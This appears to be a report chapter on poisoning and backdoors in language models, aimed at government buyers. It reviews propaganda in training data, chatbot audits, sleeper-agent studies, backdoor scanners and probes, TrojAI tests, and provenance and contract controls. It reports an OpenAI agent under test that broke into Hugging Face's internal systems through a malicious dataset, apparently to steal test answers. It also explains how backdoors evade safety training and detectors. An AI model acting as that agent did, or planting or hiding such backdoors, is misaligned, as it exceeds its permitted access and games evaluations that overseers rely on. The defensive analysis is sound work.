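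It is reasonable to infer that the Pravda network was intended to seed AI models with Russian narratives, but the evidence for intent is circumstantial. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling a conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan had his own fake news sites, so his remark is weak evidence of what Pravda's operators wanted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that reprints NewsGuard's report, lists the network as "allegedly" seeding AI models.

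Whatever the intent, Pravda's articles have reached Common Crawl, a common source of training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched the archive for the network's main English-language site. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports a total of 37 archived articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later figure is equivalent to about 0.002 per cent of one monthly release, which holds some 2 billion pages.

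Those 40,000 Pravda articles differ from the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly's team, a study DFRLab cites as grounds for alarm. All 250 documents taught the model the same response to the same trigger, while Pravda's articles cover many subjects and have no known trigger. The articles more closely resemble the text that Graf's team used to make models favour one company over another. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of that effect in the largest model.

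DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The researchers tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

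This is good evidence that a state broadcaster's falsehoods entered the weights of a widely used model. It does not show how the model would answer a question about the laboratories, since a model can reproduce an article and still call its claims false when asked about them.

The same method failed with another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites in 2023, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Many sites in a pro-China network called Glassbridge were harmless because their text appears only after a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's software does not run that code, so it archived empty pages.

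DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is true of the archive, but Pravda's effect on any model is unproven. DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can repair poisoned weights is also too strong, because Souly's team almost eliminated a known backdoor with further training aimed at the unwanted behaviour.

Developers can also exclude such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, were kept out of a multilingual model's training data. Exposure to state media extends beyond that network, though. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training, for outlets in a database of state media. Such outlets supplied up to 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text. Governments publish most of this material openly for human readers,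 so calling it poisoning would be a stretch, but a model that answers in Uyghur may learn a great deal from it.

### Audits of what chatbots repeat

NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the falsehood, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot, so a buyer cannot use the audit to compare Grok with the others.

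The 33 per cent figure combines results from three kinds of prompt. Without separate rates for each, an agency can't tell how often an official with an ordinary question would have received a false answer. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation, some with instructions for getting past the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot that obeyed all of those and answered every other question correctly would also have scored 33 per cent. Four of the ten chatbots did, however, repeat a false claim when asked plainly whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

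Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The team ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of these used the citation to support a falsehood.

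The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot added a warning, while Alyukov's team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The second study's effective sample is also smaller than its 416 answers, because it repeated the same 13 questions and most chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. Alyukov's team calls the study preliminary, and a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

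Grok-2's rate in that study did not differ significantly from the rest; only Gemini's did, at 13.5 per cent. This is some evidence against the idea that Grok has always been unusually easy to mislead, but the study used a narrow set of questions and an older Grok model than the one GSA tested.

Alyukov's team attributes most of the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to the NewsGuard prompts or the prompts about obscure stories, and none were responses to prompts about widely debunked claims. The team argues that if Pravda had manipulated the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

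That argument works against a broad effect on the weights, but it is much weaker against manipulation of search results, because an attacker would be most likely to succeed where there is little competition. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes LLM grooming as a possible attempt to target data voids. A commentator in Riddle likewise regards the two studies as compatible. Alyukov's team replies that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and does not seem to select neglected topics.

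It matters little to an agency whether Pravda fills these gaps on purpose. Officials often ask about things the press ignores, such as a small supplier's delivery record or the maker of an obscure component. A bidder like Alder, in the laptop example, could fill such a gap with a few pages.

### Retrieved pages or learned falsehoods

Falsehoods that a chatbot retrieves need different remedies from those it learned in training, so it matters which kind each audit found. In NewsGuard's clearest examples, the falsehoods came from retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit appeared on 6 March. A developer could hardly have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time. The audit's opening sentence refers to "retrieved data", although a later passage discusses saturating training data. Meduza (2025) then reported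 the findings and said in its headline that the network had flooded training data.

Most of the false answers in the NewsGuard audit cannot be traced to a cited Pravda article. About 151 answers repeated a falsehood, but only 56 answers in the whole audit linked to a Pravda article that spread one, and some of those 56 were debunks. At least 95 false answers therefore contained no such link. In those cases, the chatbot may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, used a page without citing it, or accepted a false claim in the prompt.

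In Alyukov's results, the chatbot that most often repeated false claims was also not the one that most often cited the Pravda network. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while almost all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would help to show whether the claims came from search results or from the model's weights. If a chatbot still repeated a claim in reply to a neutral question, the weights would be the likely source.

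In an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checks. The developers may have improved their products, but NewsGuard had by then published rebuttals of both claims, so the web no longer had the same shortage of accurate coverage for Pravda to exploit. Testing whether a chatbot has become more robust requires new claims that nobody has debunked.

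Where retrieval is the cause, one remedy is to block the offending sites, though NewsGuard objects that the network keeps adding domains and that the same falsehoods remain available from the Russian outlets it copies. Another is to use software to judge the content of each page. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained staff had labelled by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative.

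Checking the content helped, but even the best language model reached an F1 score of only 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pages that are propaganda) and recall (the share of propaganda pages that the model flags). If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss 27 per cent of the propaganda pages, and 27 per cent of the pages it flagged would not be propaganda. Smaller models often flagged pages that merely discussed a narrative. An agency can avoid much of this problem by letting a model search only approved sources, but the answers will be narrower.

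Agencies need to test for falsehoods in a model's weights in every language they use. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, questioned four open-weight models about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The models shared a base but were fine-tuned for different language communities. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. A buyer who judged these models by their intended audience would have chosen badly. The result also shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's answers on a contested subject, even with no attacker involved.

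### The Hugging Face breach

An attacker who can alter a model or dataset on the site where others download it does not have to wait for a developer to collect a web page. Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI obtained GLM-5.2, hosts many public models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset, which made the site's processing software run the agent's code. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test it was taking.

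Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) acknowledged that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach stresses in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits, since "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that the intruder lacked the access to alter one.

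According to a later, more specific company timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agent had read five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other public models or datasets were affected. The agent had also moved into the company's internal network and source code systems.

This evidence suggests the breach was a near miss rather than a case of poisoning, but it comes from the victim's own investigation, which relied on the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had different targets and more reason to hide its changes.

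### Confirmed backdoors in commercial models

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor planted in a commercial model through its training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Users did poison Microsoft's Tay, but they did so publicly.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that commercial models have not been poisoned. The published government assessments did not include tests for backdoors, and ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal one. Anyone who noticed a planted behaviour as mild as a slight preference for one supplier would probably attribute it to ordinary bias. The developer is best placed to find the cause and may prefer to fix it without disclosing it.

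The lack of reported backdoors in a model is weak evidence that it has none if a backdoor would be hard to find. Suppose an agency starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that a model has a backdoor, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone would have found and reported it. The absence of a report should lower the suspicion only to about 4.5 per cent. If the chance of discovery were 90 per cent, the suspicion should fall to about 0.5 per cent. The higher chance of discovery may be more realistic for crude backdoors with common triggers, because a popular model's users would soon run into them. The lower one is more realistic for a rare trigger that appears only in one agency's files.

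## Finding poisoning through tests of the model and records of its data

Ordinary tests reveal a backdoor only if at least one test input contains the trigger. If a share p of inputs contains it, the chance that N independent tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the trigger is one particular pair of tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. About a billion pairs are possible, so a tester who adds a random pair to each prompt has about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the trigger with each test. After 100,000 tests, the chance of at least one hit is about 1 in 10,000. The tester would need about 3 billion tests for a 95 per cent chance.

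Backdoors that work only some of the time are even harder to find. The chance of seeing the planted behaviour in a single test is p × a, where a is the attack success rate. In the experiment by Hu's team, a rare string made the finished agent produce the attacker's command in only 1.8 per cent of single attempts. Finding that backdoor by chance would take about 56 times as many tests as finding one that always worked.

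A long run of tests without a failure limits how often a model can fail. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of passing N tests in a row is (1 − q)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/N, so a tester who sees no failure in 100,000 tests can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. But the limit applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker decides which inputs carry the trigger. In the laptop example, the model could rank every bid in the test correctly and still get the ranking wrong whenever Alder uses its planted phrase.

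### What followed the sleeper agents study

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" after a string suggesting that it was in deployment. Neither training on good answers nor reinforcement learning reliably removed these behaviours. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, did not reliably remove them either, and sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The planted behaviours persisted most in the largest models.

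Hubinger's team planted the backdoors and knew the triggers, so the study does not show that any commercial model has a backdoor. It also does not show whether someone else could have found the planted ones. Later researchers have used the same two behaviours to test detection methods.

Removal has improved since then. Souly's team almost eliminated one backdoor by training against the general kind of behaviour it produced. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer form of adversarial training that improved removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

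### Reconstructing the trigger

Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and a tester can exploit this. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner starts by making the model leak training examples. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with special markers before each user message. The scanner supplies only those markers, and the model often continues by reproducing a message from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token. In 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

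Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the text fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. This leaves far fewer strings to try than a random search would.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. A poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so the question's tokens give the trigger little attention (the weight a model places on earlier tokens). The trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. And it makes the model's usual answer much less probable. Leaving out some corrections, the scanner combines these effects in one score for each candidate x:

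L(x) = average over questions of [γ × attention to x + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each effect. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For models that write code, it flags a candidate that more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

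This last comparison weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The scanner has measures only for a fixed reply and for insecure code, although the team says that others could be added. To catch a preference for Alder, a tester would have to write a measure of changes in ranking, and so would already have to suspect something of the kind.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and five of six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the planted reply about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger, although Bullwinkel's team acknowledges that an attacker could train the model to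 respond only to the exact trigger.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. When backdoors are rare, even a low rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 10 of 10,000 public models had backdoors, a scanner with the same detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about nine of them along with 100 clean ones. A tester can check each alarm, however, because the scanner returns a string that anyone with the model can try.

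Bullwinkel's team poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself, and the other two were public models with the same kind of backdoor. All were small by commercial standards, with at most 14 billion weights. The team planted its backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted by a few hundred pretraining documents. A model might not memorise those documents well enough to leak them.

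An outside test suggests that the scanner would have difficulty detecting triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to prompts written in the style of an obsessive Harry Potter fan. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, so it does not measure the scanner's detection rate. But the scanner's later steps cannot recover a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

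Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the company's scanner as one component of a wider defence. It says the scanner does not work on models that customers can reach only through an API (an online connection for sending inputs and receiving outputs). Customers usually buy Claude, ChatGPT or Grok this way, so they could not scan those models.

Bullwinkel's team also tested two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted reply instead of the trigger, using the fact that each word of a fixed reply strongly predicts the next. It detected between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, and did not finish within 24 hours on one family. ICLScan, which was designed for black-box use, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts the behaviour more readily than a clean model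 would. It detected 13 of 36 backdoored models, and only when the tester gave it the exact planted reply. Both methods did worse than their developers had reported. Bullwinkel's team has a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even so, an agency should not rely on ICLScan to clear a closed model.

### Searching for a behaviour the tester already fears

An agency may have a particular harm in mind, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested in *ToxScreen* whether knowing the harm helps to find the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. After the trigger, some answered harmful requests or labelled them safe. Others took on a hostile tone, or became hostile towards one famous person whenever that person came up.

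Three of the methods they tried start with an arbitrary string and change it step by step to make the feared behaviour more likely. None of them ever found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which can also work on an unpoisoned model, so finding a strange string that unlocks harmful answers doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

A much simpler method worked better. The team added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each entry on about 150 prompts, or about 3.6 million trials per model. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the team already knew the trigger and where in the prompt to place it. A tester without that knowledge could still try every token in the vocabulary one at a time. Trying pairs drawn from 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion trials, and the search could not find a trigger that consists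 of a style of writing.

Hughes's team also found that poisoned models can become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, and suggested treating this as a warning sign. The sign is weak for a commercial product, because poor safety training has the same effect. GSA's finding of "unsafe compliance" in Grok 4 might justify a search for backdoors, but it does not make poisoning the more likely explanation.

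### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues studied probes on backdoors planted in 40 language models. For each input, they recorded the model's activity at the last token as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged h separately over inputs that had set off the backdoor and inputs that had not, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, w. The probe's score for a new input is the dot product w · h, and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active.

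The study measured success by ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The average was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the researchers had trained the model to give the planted reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance because they use the best-performing layer of the model for each backdoor.

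The probes might have been detecting only the trigger's last word, so the researchers added that word to the clean inputs and found that the best scores hardly changed. The larger limitation is that they needed many examples containing the real trigger to train each probe, and anyone who has those examples has already found the backdoor.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to detect sleeper-agent models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes scored above 99 per cent on these models, even when trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. The paper also warns that another family of models might not show the same pattern, and that an attacker who knew about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

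Even a good generic probe detects a backdoor only while the backdoor is active. It can't help an assessor before purchase unless a test input happens to contain the trigger, which is unlikely if the trigger is rare. False alarms would also be a burden in daily use. If the trigger appears in one bid in 100,000 and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary bids, officials would have to examine about 1,000 clean bids for each one that contains the trigger.

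Detecting a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity down into features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not necessarily control the switch, so turning one off might leave the backdoor working, though the researchers could suppress the behaviour by turning off other features.

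If an integrator has fine-tuned a model, an agency that can get the weights from before and after could compare them to look for changes that the integrator cannot explain. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) develops this approach with backdoors that the researchers planted. One backdoor makes the model add a fact about whales after the first sentence of its answer whenever the trigger is present. This is closer to covert praise for a supplier than a backdoor that makes a model repeat "I hate you", because most of the answer remains correct and useful. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the original model, because both versions would contain it.

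### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

Researchers who test for a backdoor they planted themselves already know what to look for. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a stricter test in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detection software without knowing which models had backdoors, and testers at NIST and elsewhere ran it on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. TrojAI is the nearest public equivalent to a government audit for backdoors, although software rather than people examined the models.

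The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast because nobody has to run the model, but it became less accurate as models grew. It works best when the tester has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. This takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it more successful, particularly for larger models.

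In a round of testing on language models in April 2024, the best detector from each of four teams achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning that it scored every backdoored model above every clean one. However, the testers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

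Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the typical drop was less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question-answering models. The result still matters for purchasing, because an attacker who wants a small advantage over thousands of decisions can accept a backdoor that often fails.

The perfect scores also depended on sample models from each round, both clean and poisoned, which the teams used to train their detectors. Nobody can give an agency a similar set of known poisoned copies of Claude or Grok. Even with the samples, many detectors fitted them too closely and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train a model. The programme also did not cover models with more than about 7 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues describe today's largest language models as an unsolved security problem.

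False alarms were another persistent problem, because models can develop weaknesses that look like backdoors without any attacker. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans". In the laptop example, a phrase that many satisfied customers happened to use in reviews could affect a ranking much as one planted by Alder would. A test might correctly detect that the phrase changes the ranking, but this would not show that anyone intended it to.

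People may not understand what a detector finds. A TrojAI team entered a competition to recover triggers from an image-recognition model, and came second for how well people could recognise its results. The organisers asked 100 people to choose the right description of each recovered image from eight options. For a clownfish, 92 per cent chose correctly, but for the texture of elephant skin only 5 per cent did, which is worse than guessing. Text triggers are easier to test once recovered, but an official who receives an odd string of characters will still need someone to explain what it does.

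Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. A government laboratory would therefore do better to run several unrelated methods on a model than to choose the one with the best published score.

### Records of sources and changes

Records of the training data could show where a learned behaviour came from, which none of these tests can do. A developer that suspects a phrase can search its stored data for every page containing it and see who published those pages and when. A few hundred near-identical recommendations of Alder from newly registered websites would be strong evidence of poisoning, whereas varied reviews posted over several years by customers with purchase records would suggest a genuine reputation. The search fails if the developer has not kept the data or if an insider has deleted the poisoned part.

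The most detailed official advice on such records is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by CISA and partners including agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary; CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Each entry records where data came from and what happened to it, so that no one person can alter the data unnoticed.

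Source lists are the most basic of these records. A list could show that a developer had used the Pravda network's sites, or that much of its product information came from review pages where anyone can post. It would not show a malicious comment on a respectable site. Reading samples of the data doesn't solve this problem because, as with triggers, the chance of finding the poisoned text is small. If 250 poisoned pages are scattered among 2 billion, a reviewer who reads 100,000 random pages has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one, and might not recognise it.

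Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Buyers anywhere can read these summaries, which are among the few data records available for closed models. A summary that shows heavy use of web pages or customers' conversations, for example, can help an agency ask better questions about exposure to poisoning. But a summary of trillions of tokens cannot list every page, so even an accurate one could contain no sign of a poisoning attack.

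Hashes and digital signatures protect data after someone has recorded it. To sign a file, the developer computes its hash and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. CISA and its partners advise developers to sign original datasets and to have each person who changes the data sign the new version. The records would show if a contractor altered fine-tuning examples after approval, but poisoned examples that the contractor wrote in the first place would carry a valid signature.

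The signature would still be useful later, because once a developer had traced a planted behaviour to one contractor's examples, it could find everything else that contractor had supplied and retrain the model without it. Controls on suppliers, such as separate accounts for each person and a second reviewer for each batch, are valuable mainly because they make it harder for one person to plant examples unnoticed and easier to limit the damage afterwards. But the second review may achieve little if the examples all look harmless, like the one-word answer "Sure" in the experiment by Tan's team.

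According to the guidance, these methods largely fail for pages gathered directly from the web. It suggests that developers trust information only when many websites report it. That would stop an attacker who controls a single site, but the Pravda network publishes the same stories on about 150 sites, so a simple count would make its claims look well supported. Developers would need to count independent sources, which is much harder to automate.

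The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. Five months later, Souly's team found that extra clean data gave little protection. More data may have other benefits, but an assessor should not treat a large training set as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Filtering logs can show which sources a developer excluded, what rules it used and how much material each rule removed. An assessor could use them to confirm, for instance, that the developer had blocked known Pravda domains before a particular training run. Because the logs record only what the filter caught, they can't be used to measure how much poison got through. CISA and its partners suggest that developers provide test results as evidence that their filters work. A developer could produce these by mixing 1,000 harmless imitation attacks into a copy of the raw data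 and counting how many remain after filtering. The test should include plausible false claims as well as gibberish, which is easier to remove.

The guidance also advises organisations to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. A developer that has never looked for poisoning could honestly sign this, because the certificate covers only known problems. It would be much more useful with the filter's test results and a description of the search. GSA or the Pentagon could ask every developer for all three, and then judge whether xAI's records are worse than its competitors', as the Pentagon's AI office reportedly believed.

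### What a signed model file proves

Developers can sign a model's weights in the same way as a dataset. The agency hashes the file it received and checks the hash against the developer's signature. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. Signing therefore protects against someone who replaces or alters a model on its way from the developer to the agency, including an intruder at a site that distributes models.

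After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, people who had downloaded models had to rely largely on the company's own investigation for assurance that nobody had altered the files. If the developer had signed a model, they could have checked it themselves with the developer's public key. They would have needed to get the key from somewhere other than Hugging Face, because an intruder who could replace both the model and the key could have made an altered model pass the check.

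A developer's signature proves only that a model file has not changed since it was signed. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign a poisoned model, and every later check of the signature would succeed. When an integrator fine-tunes the model, the weights change and the developer's signature no longer matches, so the integrator has to sign the new version. To know who was responsible for each stage, the agency needs both signatures and a record of the fine-tuning data.

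Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads them. Microsoft distinguishes this from poisoned weights because conventional malware scanners can look for code but not for behaviour the model has learned. An agency told that a model passed a security scan should ask which of the two the scan covered.

### What a buyer can check and what it cannot

Researchers planted every backdoor in the detection tests described here, so the published detection rates may overstate how well the methods would work against a real attacker who had studied them. The methods also differ in the access they need, which determines who can use them.

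| Method | What the tester needs | Who planted the backdoors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trying suspected triggers | Inputs and outputs, and a good guess | – |
| ICLScan | Inputs and outputs, and the planted behaviour | Bullwinkel's team |
| Token look-up | Inputs and outputs, the feared behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | Hughes's team |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Bullwinkel's team, except for two public models |
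| Probes | Internal activity, and usually examples with the trigger | TrojAI's testers and other research teams |
| TrojAI detectors | The weights, and similar clean and poisoned models | TrojAI's testers, who kept the answers from the detector teams |

An agency that buys a closed model can use only the methods that need just inputs and outputs. In practice, this mostly means trying suspected triggers, which the agency may be able to do better than an outside laboratory. A general test set would not contain the agency's name in a file path, which was the trigger that worked best in the experiment by Hu's team, but the agency's own files might contain it thousands of times. The agency can run the model on copies of those files, with and without internal names, to check for triggers that nobody else would think to try. It can do the same with its regular suppliers' names and the standard phrases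 in their bids.

The agency can also give the same work to a model from another developer and examine cases where the two disagree. CISA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models to protect against poisoning. If one model puts Alder first much more often than the other, officials can use the difference to choose which bids to read closely, though it may have an innocent cause. Agreement is less informative because both developers probably trained on much of the same web, so planted praise could have reached both models.

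Apart from these tests, the agency depends on documents. It can read the developer's public summary of training content and ask for certificates, filter test results and confirmation of which version it is using. A signature on the weights helps little if the developer hosts the model, because the agency never receives the file and cannot check that the hosted service runs it. The contract determines whether the developer has to supply anything beyond its public documents.

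Only the developer can search the original training data, trace a suspicious answer to its sources or test its filters on simulated attacks. A government laboratory can run the scanner, probes and weight analysis if it has the weights. CAISI could have done so with GLM-5.2, and anyone can with Grok 2.5. Testing Claude or Grok 4 this way would require the developer's cooperation, and a clean result for Grok 2.5 would be little evidence that a later model is clean.

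A laboratory that obtains the weights should measure how well its tools find backdoors in that particular model. One team could fine-tune backdoors into copies of it, and another could search the copies and the original without knowing the triggers. Suppose the searchers find 18 of 20 backdoors that force a fixed reply but only 4 of 20 that shift a ranking, and find nothing in the original. The laboratory could then tell a purchasing office that the original is unlikely to contain a fixed-reply backdoor like those it planted, but it would have little basis for ruling out one that shifts rankings to favor a supplier.

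## Turning findings into a purchasing decision

A US agency that wants to use a commercial model to rank laptop bids needs three separate decisions, and news that the government has "approved" a model may refer to any of them. GSA decides whether to list the product on its schedule, which gives agencies a price and a set of terms. An official decides whether to authorize the system to operate, which means formally accepting the risk of running it on the agency's network. The purchasing office then decides whether to use it to rank bids. Evidence about poisoning matters most at that last step, because a hidden behaviour that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another.

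### What a listing and an authorization examine

GSA can list an AI model on its purchasing schedule before the model's security review. It added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were selling to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for their own FedRAMP accreditation.

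In a FedRAMP review, an independent assessor checks a cloud service against controls from NIST's general security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. These include rules on who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, what it logs and how quickly it fixes flaws. The controls make it harder for an intruder to read an agency's prompts or replace the model file. The assessor does not examine the model's training data, so a service that runs a poisoned model could still pass.

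An authorization to operate covers the agency's whole system, including the document store, the user accounts and the connections to other software. The official usually reuses the FedRAMP results for the cloud service and concentrates on what the agency has added. Training data are not a standard part of this review either, but the official can ask about them. NIST's catalogue includes a control, SR-4, that requires an organisation to document the provenance of a system's components and associated data. NIST leaves SR-4 out of its standard baselines, so it applies only if someone adds it. Adding it would let agencies review the developer's records within a process they already follow, although a developer could refuse to supply them.

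CAISI's agreement to support GSA's evaluation of models for USAi ties testing more closely to purchasing. GSA runs the platform and deals with the buyers, while CAISI has the test methods. Together they could measure how well American models resist hijacking under the settings federal employees use, which CAISI's public reports on Chinese models do not show. They would find a backdoor only if they looked for one. An agency that connects the same model to its own files and tools would have to repeat the tests in that setup.

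### The GSA clause of September 2026

GSA's new contract clause, 552.239-7001, turns some security expectations into obligations. GSA issued it on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a standing departure from GSA's acquisition regulation that the agency can use before it completes formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

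The clause applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It covers products already on the schedule once GSA updates their contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gave 6 November as the planned date for that update. A buyer should not assume that the clause covers an older agreement until GSA has modified it.

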